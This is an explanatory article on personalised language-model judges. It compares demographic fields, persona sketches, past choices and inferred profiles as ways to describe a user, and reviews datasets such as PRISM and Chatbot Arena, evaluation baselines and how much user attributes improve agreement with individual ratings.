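# Preference histories and written persona descriptions as ways to tell a model judge who the user is

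## What a personalised judge is and the ways to describe a user to it

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text, most often the answers of other language models. Developers use such judges to compare chatbots and to produce training signals, because human raters are slow and expensive. Most judges are designed to give verdicts that people in general would accept. A personalised judge instead predicts how one particular person would rate an answer, or which of two answers that person would choose. This requires information about the person, which may be a list of attributes such as age and country, a few sentences of self-description, or a record of earlier choices. This information is called the judge's conditioning. An unconditioned judge is the same model grading the same answers without it.

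### Choosing between answers and scoring one answer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method and distinguished two main ways of using it. In pairwise judging, the model receives a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise judging, it receives a single answer and scores it, on a scale of 1 to 10 in the paper's prompt.

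Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as the number of chatbots grows, since ten chatbots form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. It is also prone to position bias, a tendency to favor whichever answer comes first (or, less often, second). The usual remedy is to run the judge twice with the order swapped and count a win only when both runs agree. Pointwise judging doesn't need pairs, but it can miss a small difference between two good answers, and its scores tend to shift more when a developer replaces the judge model.

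Human verdicts differ in a similar way. Someone choosing between two answers can compare them directly, while someone scoring an answer needs a standard, which can change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found such a change among visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots, who became more likely over 2023 and 2024 to reject both answers from the same unchanged pair of models. A person's old scores are therefore probably a less stable guide to them than their old choices.

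### Why a good prediction of the average rater can be wrong about a person

The standard prompt from Zheng and colleagues instructs the model to act as an impartial judge and to be as objective as possible. This suits questions with a correct answer better than matters of taste. For example, if three people compare the same two answers, two may prefer A and one may prefer B. A judge with no information about the individual users can give only one verdict. Its best choice is A, which matches the preferences of two people but not the third.

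If a share *p* of raters prefers A, a judge given no information about the user can agree with at most the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. A perfect personalised judge could improve on that limit by ten percentage points where nine people in ten prefer A, and by fifty where opinion splits evenly. The room for improvement therefore depends on how much people disagree about the items, regardless of how the user is described.

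In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators judge each of 1,400 pairs of chatbot answers, half for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and allowed "neutral" as a verdict. An annotator's label differed from the majority label in 20% of harmlessness cases and 23% of helpfulness cases. A judge that predicted the majority label perfectly would still be wrong about the individual in all of those cases, and its errors would fall mostly on people with unusual tastes.

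### The prompt and the task

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, wrote a prompt for this task that has four parts:

1. An instruction to select the answer that this user would most likely prefer.
2. Information about the user.
3. The item to judge, which is the user's question followed by answers A and B.
4. An answer format, here a single letter, with an optional number from 1 to 100 for the model's certainty.

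The instruction replaces the demand for impartiality. He and colleagues go further and tell the model not to make its own assessment. They also split the verdict into two prompts. They first ask the model whether the person has a preference at all and, only if it answers yes, ask which option the person prefers.

Let *x* be the item, a conversation with two candidate answers, and let *y* be user *u*'s verdict on it (A, B or neutral). Let *z* be the representation of the user, which is the text in part 2. The judge *J* predicts *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *z*). For the unconditioned judge, *z* is empty. Agreement is the share of items for which *ŷ* equals *y*. In the pointwise version, *x* holds one answer and *y* is a number, so researchers may instead measure the distance between the prediction and the rating.

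The verdict *y* has to come from the user being modelled, which makes it a first-person label. If someone else guesses the verdict from the user's profile, it is a third-person label, and a judge that matches it has only matched another reader of the same profile.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) assume in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* that each user has a hidden function *R* that assigns every answer a value, and that the user picks the answer with the higher value. A choice between answers A and B reveals the sign of *R*(A) − *R*(B), but not the size of the difference or the reason for it. On this view, all the kinds of conditioning are indirect evidence about *R*.

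### One invented user in five forms

Tomasz Wrona, an invented user, asks a chatbot, "My daughter wants to leave university and train as an electrician. What should I say to her?" Answer A has four sentences and advises him to ask her to finish the year, then support her either way. Answer B is three times as long, lists seven things to consider and leaves the decision to him. The judge has to predict which answer he prefers.

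| Conditioning | What part 2 of the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Demographic fields | Age: 58. Sex: male. Born in: Poland. Lives in: United Kingdom. Education: vocational. Employment: self-employed. Marital status: married. Religion: Catholic. Political affiliation: none. |
| Persona sketch | "I run a joinery workshop with two employees. I believe in hard work and keeping your word. I like people who say what they mean." |
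| Three past choices | *Wine stain on an oak table:* chose a four-line method over a twelve-step guide. *Lending a nephew £5,000:* chose "only if you can afford to lose it" over a list of pros and cons. *A 20 mph limit in towns:* chose a long answer with the case for and against over a short answer in favour. |
| Items retrieved from 60 past choices | *Lending a nephew £5,000:* as above. *Is 19 too old for an apprenticeship?* chose an answer with wage figures over an encouraging one. *Refusing a job to a brother's son:* chose a blunt three-sentence message over a gentle one. |
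| Inferred profile | "Tomasz wants practical answers that commit to a recommendation, especially about family and work. He has little patience for lists of considerations. On public controversies he wants both sides." |

(The table shortens the past choices. A real prompt would normally include the question and the full text of both answers for each one, so a handful of examples can be much longer than the rest of the prompt.)

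The demographic fields are the easiest to collect. Users fill in a short form once, in a few minutes, and their answers can be reused for every later question, though the form asks them to disclose things like religion and politics. A reader might guess from these fields that Tomasz respects manual trades, but that doesn't help here because both answers leave room for the daughter's plan and differ mainly in how they give advice. Dong and colleagues call this problem persona sparsity. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor does little to help predict which drinks they like. Persona sparsity is one explanation for the low reliability they found in judges that rely on personas.

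A persona sketch takes one open question and some effort to write. It lets Tomasz choose what matters about him, and his remark about people who say what they mean points towards answer A. But a reader has to assume that he likes the same things in a chatbot as in people. The sketch also contains nothing about how long an answer he will tolerate, and a person asked for their values may well describe the ones they would like to have.

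Past choices come from behaviour, so they avoid that last difficulty. Annotators in a study by He and colleagues took just under a minute on average to give a verdict, and about five minutes more to explain it aloud. Eight examples would therefore take a person under eight minutes, or about three quarters of an hour with explanations. On a working chatbot, ratings may accumulate as people use it, with no extra time needed.

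Two of Tomasz's three choices, the wine stain and the loan, fit a taste for short answers, but they also fit a taste for answers that commit to one course. For the speed limit he chose the longer text, which counts against a simple rule of "shorter is better". Beyond that, a reader can only guess. Ryan and colleagues call this difficulty preference attribution, and note that a choice alone doesn't show whether content or presentation decided it. The twelve-step guide may also have been a bad answer that nearly everyone would have rejected, in which case the example contains almost no information about Tomasz in particular.

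Retrieval selects the few items from a long history that are most useful for the present case, and the LaMP benchmark supplies long user records for testing it. Collecting the history takes the most effort. Sixty choices would take nearly an hour at the pace He and colleagues recorded, and the system must also run a search for each new question. The reader then sees Tomasz deciding about family and work, where he consistently took the blunter or more concrete answer, so A looks likely. The speed-limit question has dropped out, so the reader can no longer tell that he sometimes wants both sides. That loss is harmless for the question about his daughter, but much depends on how the search measures similarity. The apprenticeship question is close in topic, but there he chose between figures and encouragement, which is not the choice he faces now.

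An inferred profile requires a preference history and one or more calls to a model that writes the description. The text is short and can be reused for many later questions. Tomasz could read it and correct it, which he could hardly do with sixty raw choices. It is also the easiest form to apply, since it almost explicitly favours answer A. However, it presents a hypothesis as a fact. "Little patience for lists" may rest on two choices, and another model could have written from the same history that Tomasz trusts advice that sounds like experience. A reader who has only the profile can't check it against the choices.

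### PRISM and Chatbot Arena

Two datasets supply much of the evidence on personalised judges. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Participants spent 70 minutes on the task on average, at £9 an hour, or about £10.50 each. They began with a survey that covers:

- demographic fields, including age, gender, education, employment, ethnicity, religion, and countries of birth and residence;
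- a self-written description of their values;
- a self-written "constitution" that sets out how an AI model should behave;
- ratings of how important they consider qualities such as factuality and creativity.

Each participant then held up to six conversations, some on any subject they liked and others on their values or a controversial topic. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers from 21 models.

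Researchers can turn these scores into choices between pairs of answers, with four rated answers yielding six pairs. Dong and colleagues treat a gap of ten points or less as a tie. Since each person's profile and ratings share an identifier, PRISM can support every form of conditioning in the table above. But the sample leans White, Western and educated. PRISM's researchers also told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, which makes it hard to detect a preference about length, such as Tomasz's.

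*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later to judge new models. One condition put only demographic fields in a chatbot's prompt, and another added a profile that GPT-4o had written from the participant's fields, stated preferences and rated conversations. A judge can be given the same types of description, but here they shaped the chatbot's answers rather than a judge's verdicts.

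Chatbot Arena, the website that Chen and colleagues studied, collects much less about each person. A visitor types any message, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to get so many different people to use one scoring standard. They had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million votes.

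Work on personalised judges needs the text of the answers as well as the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) provides both for 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023. Each record has the conversations, the model names, the vote, an anonymised user identifier, the language, a timestamp and content-moderation tags. The records don't include users' ages, countries, occupations or self-descriptions, so only methods based on past choices can use the dataset.

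Even those methods have little data on each user. The release covers 13,383 users, with an average of about two and a half conversations each. Chen and colleagues also explain that the platform tells voters apart by network address. Two people in one household may therefore appear as one user, and one person who votes from both home and work may appear as two.

Ryan and colleagues filtered both datasets into a benchmark, PersonalRewardBench. They kept only users with at least five pairs, then only questions that a model rated as open to personal taste, then only pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed strongly. This left 723 PRISM users with a median of 22 pairs each, and 131 Arena users with a median of 7. Because the filters remove the easy pairs, almost any judge should show lower agreement on this benchmark than on the raw data, and figures from the two are not directly comparable.

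## How to tell whether information about the user helps

Third-person labels come from annotators who have read the user's profile. These labels can make a judge look better than it is, because the judge and the annotators may be wrong about the user in the same way. Most people who read Tomasz Wrona's persona sketch would probably expect him to choose the short answer about his daughter, and a model would probably expect the same. They would agree even if Tomasz preferred the long one.

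### When the annotators read the profile too

Two very high agreement figures come from people who read a profile of the user. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that links each question to its author's earlier ones. Each question has a rubric listing about five points that an answer should cover for that user. A model wrote one answer in each pair with the rubric in view and the other with instructions to avoid the rubric's points. Five annotators divided the pairs among themselves and scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the same rubric. A model judge that also had the rubric favoured the same answer as the annotators in 97.5% of pairs.

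The annotators scored the answer written to fit the rubric higher in 2,827 pairs, gave equal scores in three, and never favoured the other answer. Always picking the answer written to fit the rubric would therefore have matched them 99.9% of the time. The researchers had also rewritten answers that the annotators criticised, affecting 156 pairs in a first round and 26 in a second. So the 97.5% shows that a model can check a text against a rubric. The user never saw either answer, and might have cared more about length or tone than about anything in the rubric.

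Working out what a user wants is much harder without the rubric. The best model that Ma and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended answer in about 98% to 99% of pairs when it had both the rubric and the user's history, and in 72% to 76% when it had neither. It still did better than chance without them because many rubric points are things that most people would want from an answer. Existing reward models, which are trained to score answers, tended to do worse when the user's earlier posts were added to the prompt.

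The other figure, 90.1%, is how often the model judge matched the majority verdict of nine computer science graduate students in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (Li, Zhong and Kamalloo, 2026). The study used URS Bench, a collection of user questions from 2024, and added profiles that a model had written from posts on the social network Bluesky. The students read a profile, compared two answers to a question, and chose the one that was more personalised and useful. They made 419 judgements. The person in the profile had not asked the question, so there could be no first-person label. The students also had to look for personalisation, which a real user may not care about.

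Judging on someone else's behalf is difficult. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), annotators compared answers to coding questions from the viewpoint of a persona that was not their own. Several admitted they skimmed long answers and relied on rules of thumb. They also found it hard to tell whether an answer met a technical request they didn't share or fully understand. Labels from people who judge from a profile may therefore reflect their own habits as well as the profile.

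### Personalised answers that model judges overrate

Models and profile readers agree much less without a rubric. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected 550 real conversations by 50 users from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, mainly to find out whether tests with invented users are misleading. They divided personalisation into three stages and had three paid annotators check the models' work at each one.

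In the first stage, a model reads a user's conversations and lists lasting facts and preferences. Annotators made 5,949 judgements on these attributes, and flagged an additional 22% of them when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Just over half of the flagged attributes were overgeneralisations, such as inferring from one translation request that a user is learning French. In other cases the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user, such as crediting someone with five years of marketing experience because they had asked for a fictional cover letter. A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels caught many of these errors. In a test on 250 attributes, having the model revise the ones the classifier flagged raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

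The second stage is to decide which attributes should affect the answer to a new question. The annotators made 11,919 judgements and marked about 20% of attributes as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music. The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.60 between pairs of models, 0.43 between pairs of annotators, and only 0.30 between a model and an annotator. Agreement among several model judges is therefore poor evidence that people would agree with them.

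In the third stage, the five models wrote answers using only attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators compared each answer with a generic one, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised answer). The average across 1,101 ratings was 3.18, barely above neutral, and 54.6% of the personalised answers did no better than the generic ones. When the same models acted as judges, their average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02, and their ratings correlated with the human ones at only 0.11 to 0.38. Several models gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned the user's attributes, for example by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning". Such phrases made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. The models that used them most often when writing also rewarded them most when judging, but with only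 five models this pattern is tentative.

These annotators were also judging for strangers. The WildChat users took no part in the study, so nobody knows which answers they would have liked. The annotators' own ratings correlated with each other at about 0.33, which makes their average a weak standard for any one person. The Language Interaction Lab's *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* acknowledges this, saying that averaging people into one standard removes the variation that personalisation is meant to serve. The study does show that models and profile readers do not always agree closely. Their agreement was nearly perfect when both had a checklist and poor when both had to decide for themselves what a good personalised answer is.

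### When users judge for themselves

Studies with first-person labels are rare. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 personalisation papers from ACL 2025, a major language-processing conference, and found only two that had run studies with real end users. The paper's own system infers a researcher's interests from papers the researcher selects, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. In tests with synthetic users, a model judge that could see the user's papers chose the tailored suggestions over generic ones more than 90% of the time. Five real users in a pilot liked the two kinds about equally often.

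In the main study, 21 computer scientists used the system for 90 minutes each and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Balepur and colleagues then asked four model judges to predict which outputs a participant had disliked. The judges saw the same context as the participant, plus six worked examples. The test contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, so a rule that always predicted "liked" would be right about two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that rule.

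*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 participants to compare pairs of answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT. Participants also supplied a profile, a list of preferences and some recent events from their lives. For each question, a model wrote one answer with nine of these "memories" in its prompt and one with none. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without in 41.9%, and called the rest about equal. When the model was told to use memories wherever possible, the preference for the answer without them rose to 49.3%.

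The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the question, the memories and both answers, and asked it to predict the participant's choice. On 291 pairs where the participant had a strong preference, it was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 55.0% for always choosing the answer without memories. With the answers shown in both orders, the judge picked the one with memories in 67.2% of pairs, while the participants picked it in 45.0%. Zhang and colleagues found the same bias, but here the users themselves disagreed with the judge. The researchers selected the pairs in which memories changed the answer most, so the bias could be smaller on everyday questions.

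*PRISM-X* compares people with simulations of them. Kirk and colleagues had each of their 530 returning participants talk to four models side by side and then rank them. One was a standard model, one had information about the user in its prompt, and two were trained further on PRISM ratings, one on pooled ratings and the other with an added component for each individual. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using a prompt that contained the person's demographic fields, description of their values, and wishes for AI behaviour. In one condition it ranked transcripts of the person's real conversations, and in another it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked those.

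| | Picks the person's favourite model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 0 |
| Simulation, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulation, person's real transcripts | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's ratings against their own ranking | 68.8% | 0.57 |

(Kendall's tau compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 on average for random rankings.)

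The four models' popularity among simulated users correlated with their popularity among real users at 0.98 to 0.99. But even with the real transcripts, the simulation picked the wrong favourite for about 60% of the rankings. It could help a developer learn which model most people prefer, but it is a poor guide to what one person prefers.

The simulation was also far more sensitive to order. With the positions randomised, people ranked the model in the first position best in 24.1% of trials and the one in the last position best in 28.6%. For the simulation that held its own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Its messages in those conversations were more polished and more inclined to agree than a real user's, repeated details from its profile, and varied less from one simulated person to the next. GPT-4o was an old model by the time of the study, and Kirk and colleagues describe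 their method as relatively naive, so better simulators may narrow these gaps.

The results don't show how much the user descriptions helped. GPT-4o beat chance, but people and simulations favored longer answers to a similar degree, and a model can exploit a shared preference like that without any information about the individual. Measuring the descriptions' effect would require running the same simulation without them.

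### Five comparisons

A sound test needs labels from the users themselves and several comparisons. Each of the first four comparisons below tests a different explanation for a good score, and the fifth indicates how much the score could still improve.

| Comparison | How to obtain it | What it tells you |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Guess at random among the allowed verdicts | Whether the judge's verdicts are related to the user's at all |
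| Unconditioned judge | Run the same model on the same items with no user information | Whether the information adds to what the judge already gets right |
| Most frequent verdict | Find the verdict this person gave most often in the past and predict it every time | Whether the judge knows more than the person's general leaning |
| Other-person control | Insert a different person's information and keep everything else fixed | Whether it matters that the information belongs to this user |
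| Test-retest consistency | Ask the person to judge the same items again later | How much error comes from the person's own inconsistency |

Chance is the easiest baseline to beat, at 50% for a choice between two answers and 33% if "neutral" is a third option. A judge can do much better than chance by recognising good answers in general, so it is more useful to measure how much its accuracy improves when it is given information about the user. Accuracy can also fall. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an existing reward model predicted 58.8% of participants' choices without their memories and 52.9% with them.

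A baseline that always predicts a person's most frequent verdict matters when people lean heavily one way, because someone who rates nearly every answer "harmless" is easy to predict without reading anything. For harmlessness, He and colleagues found that repeating each annotator's most common label was right 50.2% of the time, slightly more than the 49.0% their judges averaged with the annotator's own examples in the prompt. For helpfulness, the judges averaged 52.7% and the baseline 46.4%. The most frequent verdict should come from the person's history, since computing it from the test items would use the labels being predicted. In a pairwise test with the order shuffled, researchers have to define the leaning by some property of the answers, such as which is longer, because "usually picks A" has no meaning.

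The other-person control tests whether a profile helps because it describes the user or only because it changes the prompt. Adding any profile may, for instance, make the judge favour long answers less, which could raise agreement for nearly everyone. Researchers therefore measure agreement when the judge has the user's own information and subtract the average agreement when it has other people's. He and colleagues did this by giving their judge the examples of each of the other annotators, and found a modest advantage for the right person's examples.

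*UXBench Pro* (2026) applies the same logic to written profiles. An evaluator with no profile preferred the non-personalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons, and an evaluator with the user's true profile preferred it in 54.8%. Replacing the true profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of this 7.7-point drop, so about 4.4 points depended on the profile being the right one and about 3.3 came from having any profile. These figures don't show whether the evaluator's preferences moved closer to the user's.

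Comparing the user's history with a stranger's can also overstate how much the user's history helps. Suppose agreement is 60% with no information, 62% with the user's own history and 55% with a stranger's. The user's history beats the stranger's by seven points, but five of those arise because the stranger's history misleads the judge, and only two are an improvement over giving no information. Reporting both comparisons avoids this confusion. The choice of stranger matters as well, since comparing with someone who has very similar tastes would hide the benefit of the user's history.

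Test-retest consistency is often treated as a ceiling on a judge's accuracy, on the reasoning that no judge can predict a person's choices more reliably than the person repeats them. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* returned after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% for preferences that were strong the first time and 58.6% for slight ones.

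The ceiling can be higher than the retest figure. Ignoring ties, suppose a person chooses answer A with probability *q* each time they see a pair, independently of their earlier choices. They give the same verdict twice with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², but a judge that always predicts their likelier choice is right with probability *q* or 1 − *q*, whichever is larger. If *q* is 0.8 on every pair, the person repeats their verdict 68% of the time and the best judge is right 80% of the time. If the person is instead certain about 36% of pairs and chooses at random with equal probability on the rest, they still repeat their verdict 68% of the time, but no judge can exceed 68%. A retest figure of 68% therefore puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. The *PRISM-X* figure also doesn't capture changes of mind over days or weeks, because it compares two kinds of answer given in the same trial.

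Even a score near the ceiling may not come from knowledge of the individual. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained a small model that reached 72.8% on strong preferences, close to the 73.9% retest figure. The model scores each pair on features such as length, headings and the relevance of the memories, and applies the same weights to everyone. Its two largest weights are for headings and length. Features unrelated to memories were enough to reach 67.0%, so most of what the model learned was probably taste the participants shared.

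### Why accuracy and correlation can disagree

Accuracy measures how close each of a judge's predictions is to the true rating, either by whether they agree or by the distance between them. Correlation across people measures whether the judge predicts higher ratings for the people who gave higher ratings. In this invented example, six people rate the same answer from 1 to 5, and two judges predict their ratings.

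| Person | Own rating | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Beth | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Carla | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dina | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emil | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Farah | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Both judges are exactly right about Carla and Dina and off by one point for everyone else, so each matches 33% of the ratings, with an average error of two-thirds of a point. Judge 1 predicts 3 for everybody, so its predictions contain no information about how these people differ, and their correlation with the ratings is undefined. Judge 2's predictions correctly separate the people who liked the answer from those who didn't, and although they exaggerate the difference, their correlation with the ratings is 1.

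The other-person control would also distinguish the two judges. If Amir swaps descriptions with Emil, and Beth with Farah, Judge 1's predictions stay the same, but Judge 2's average error triples to two points. Judge 2's agreement stays at 33% because it was already wrong about those four people, so a researcher who looked only at exact matches would miss the effect.

A judge can also have a high correlation and poor accuracy. If it rated everyone one point too high, it would never be exactly right, but its correlation would still be 1. Something similar happened in the third stage of the study by Zhang and colleagues, where Llama 3.3 70B inflated its ratings more than any other judge but also had the highest correlation with the human ratings, measured across answers rather than people. In survey research, too, accuracy and correlation have supported different conclusions about the same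 predictions.

Researchers also need to check whether a correlation is computed across answers, people, or both. If it pools many answers and many people, a judge can score well just by predicting which answers are popular. The 0.99 correlation in *PRISM-X* is an extreme case because it compares the average popularity of four models and contains no information about individuals. To measure whether a judge tracks differences between people, researchers should compute the correlation across people separately for each answer and average the results.

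A judge that chooses between two answers for a user only needs to rank them as that user would. A constant error doesn't change the ranking. If the judge scores every answer one point too high, the extra point cancels when it compares the two. Agreement with the user's own pairwise choices measures directly whether the judge ranks answers correctly for that user, provided that the test includes enough pairs on which people disagree.

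## Demographic fields and written persona sketches

A judge that receives only a user's age, education and religion has to infer their preferences about chatbot answers from what it learned in training about people who share those traits. It may have learned, for example, that tradesmen in their fifties like plain advice, and so predict that Tomasz Wrona will choose the short answer about his daughter. The prediction can be wrong because tradesmen have no such preference, or because they do and Tomasz is an exception. A persona sketch gives the judge the person's own words instead, but the judge still has to infer from a general statement, such as "I believe in hard work", which of two texts the person would choose.

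### When an attribute can change the verdict

Even a real difference between groups may leave every verdict unchanged. Suppose users fall into two groups of equal size, and a judge knows exactly what share of each group prefers answer A. The judge's best strategy is to predict the majority choice in the user's group.

| Group 1 preferring A | Group 2 preferring A | Best agreement without the attribute | Best agreement with it |
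|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the second row the groups differ by 20 points, but most people in both prefer A, so the judge predicts A for everyone whether or not it is given the attribute. The attribute raises agreement only when the two groups have different majorities. A judge that predicts a rating or a probability could still benefit in the second row, because its predictions can change without crossing 50%. A real judge also has to estimate these shares, and a wrong estimate for a group can make its verdicts worse than they would be with no information.

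### Dong, Hu and Collier's test of four models

In 2024, Dong and colleagues gave personas to four model judges, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, which newer models have since outperformed. The personas consisted mostly of demographic fields. Those for PRISM, for example, listed age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion. In all four datasets, the judges chose between two options, so random guessing would be right half the time.

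| Dataset | What the judge had to identify | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The chatbot answer this person rated higher | 72.2% | 65.6% | 72.8% | 72.0% |
| OpinionQA | The answer this person gave to a survey question | 62.9% | 56.9% | 63.5% | 61.6% |
| Empathetic Conversations | The essay this person wrote about a news article | 50.7% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 54.1% |
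| Personal Reddit | The reply this person wrote | 94.9% | 79.6% | 94.6% | 96.4% |

Only PRISM tests the task a personalised judge is meant to do. OpinionQA, drawn from Pew Research surveys in the United States, tests whether a model can predict opinions, and the other two test whether it can recognise an author. Personal Reddit is easy because its posts contain clues to the writer's attributes. For instance, someone who recalls watching *Twin Peaks* after school was probably at school around 1990. Dong and colleagues themselves doubt that this dataset measures personalisation.

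They attribute the low scores elsewhere largely to persona sparsity, meaning that a persona may contain nothing relevant to the case at hand. Longer questionnaires only partly help, because it is hard to know in advance which attributes will matter for a given question, and people often leave long surveys incomplete.

### How much the personas contributed

Part of the 72.8% agreement on PRISM comes from what the judge could tell from the answers alone. When Dong and colleagues ran the test without a persona, agreement was 68.5% on PRISM, 57.5% on OpinionQA and 49.8% on Empathetic Conversations, so the personas added 4.3, 6.0 and 9.3 points. On PRISM, the judge achieved about four-fifths of its improvement over chance without a persona. The caption attributes this comparison to Command R+, but the figures with a persona match those reported for GPT-4.

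The researchers also removed some of the fields and reported GPT-4's results separately for cases where it was more and less certain. Pooling the two groups gives the overall agreement. The religion-only row comes from Dong and colleagues' June 2024 preprint, where they call religion a less important feature.

| Fields in the prompt | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72.7% (720 of 991) | 63.4% (1,911 of 3,015) |
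| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% (698 of 988) | 61.2% (1,845 of 3,015) |
| Religion only | 72.7% (723 of 995) | 58.8% (1,773 of 3,015) |
| None | 68.5% | 57.5% |

On PRISM, religion alone did as well as all nine fields together. The preprint attributes this to one of the two answers often being so much better that the person's choice was obvious whoever they were. The researchers had dropped ties, which probably contributed to this because it left the pairs on which people had a clear favourite.

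On OpinionQA, neither option is better written than the other, so the judge has fewer cues besides the persona. The full set of demographic fields beat religion alone by 4.6 points on this dataset, which is more convincing evidence that the model used the fields.

The published version of the study replaces the religion-only test with separate tests of location, ethnicity and education. The counts for these give only 59% to 61% agreement on PRISM, well below the 68.5% without any persona. If the figures are right, adding a single uninformative field can substantially lower agreement. But these tests cover only 818 to 860 cases instead of about 990, so they may not be comparable with the others. Neither version's results suggest that demographic fields account for much of the 72.8%.

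### Certainty thresholds and human readers

To deal with persona sparsity, Dong and colleagues trusted only the verdicts that the judge gave a high certainty score out of 100. They report that, with a threshold of 80, GPT-4 was right on 90.8% of the high-certainty PRISM cases (the printed count, 108 of 120, gives 90.0%). However, only 120 of the 991 cases met the threshold, and GPT-4 was right on 70.3% of the rest. On OpinionQA, it was right on 80.4% of the 480 high-certainty cases and 60.2% of the other 2,535.

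The method depends on a model that can estimate its own certainty. GPT-3.5 gave high certainty on nearly all of OpinionQA, and it was no more accurate on those cases than on the few where it gave low certainty. Allowing the judge to declare a tie did not replace certainty estimates, because the models rarely declared one.

A model judge can also be highly certain when the persona is uninformative. In the preprint, GPT-4 was still highly certain on 92 PRISM cases when given only the person's religion, and was right on 88% of them. These were probably pairs in which one answer was plainly better. A developer who keeps only the high-certainty verdicts may therefore be left with the cases in which personal taste matters least. Certainty did depend on the profile on OpinionQA, where the number of high-certainty cases fell from 480 with all fields to 239 with three and 10 with religion alone.

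People predicted answers about as well as GPT-4 when given the same profiles. Thirty annotators in the United States read the profiles of OpinionQA respondents and predicted their answers to 300 questions, with three annotators per question. The majority verdict was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4 and 59.6% for individual annotators. This suggests that the profiles limit accuracy more than the model does, though people and models might overlook the same useful information.

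### How much of a rating the attributes explain

A regression fitted to real ratings gives a more direct estimate of how much information the attributes contain. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, did this for ten datasets of texts that people had rated for qualities such as politeness or toxicity. Their model predicts each rating from the rater's attributes and an adjustment for each text that captures how people in general responded to it. They then divided the variance of the ratings, a measure of how much the ratings differ, into the shares explained by the attributes and by the text, and an unexplained remainder.

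| What people rated or chose | Attributes | Text | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 2.9% | 29.0% | 68.1% |
| Irony in social media posts | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% |
| Toxicity of social media posts | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% |
| Vote in the 2012 US presidential election | 71.9% | n/a | 28.1% |

Across the ten datasets, the attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The highest figure comes from a dataset that also recorded people's attitudes and behaviour, such as their media habits. The unexplained variance includes inconsistency and carelessness, but also personality, experience and beliefs that no one had asked about. The regression ignores combinations of attributes, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

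Hu and Collier then gave the attributes to six language models and asked them to predict individual ratings in four of the datasets, using 600 cases from each. The benefits were modest and differed by model. For toxicity, the attributes reduced the average error by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the predictions explained slightly less of the variation in the ratings than they did without the attributes. The attributes seem to have moved the predictions closer to the ratings overall without improving how they ranked the cases. GPT-4, the best of the six models, did slightly worse on toxicity with the attributes.

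The improvements were largest for texts on which many people disagreed by a small amount. There is little to correct when nearly everyone agrees, and the attributes rarely moved predictions far enough when opinions ran from one end of the scale to the other.

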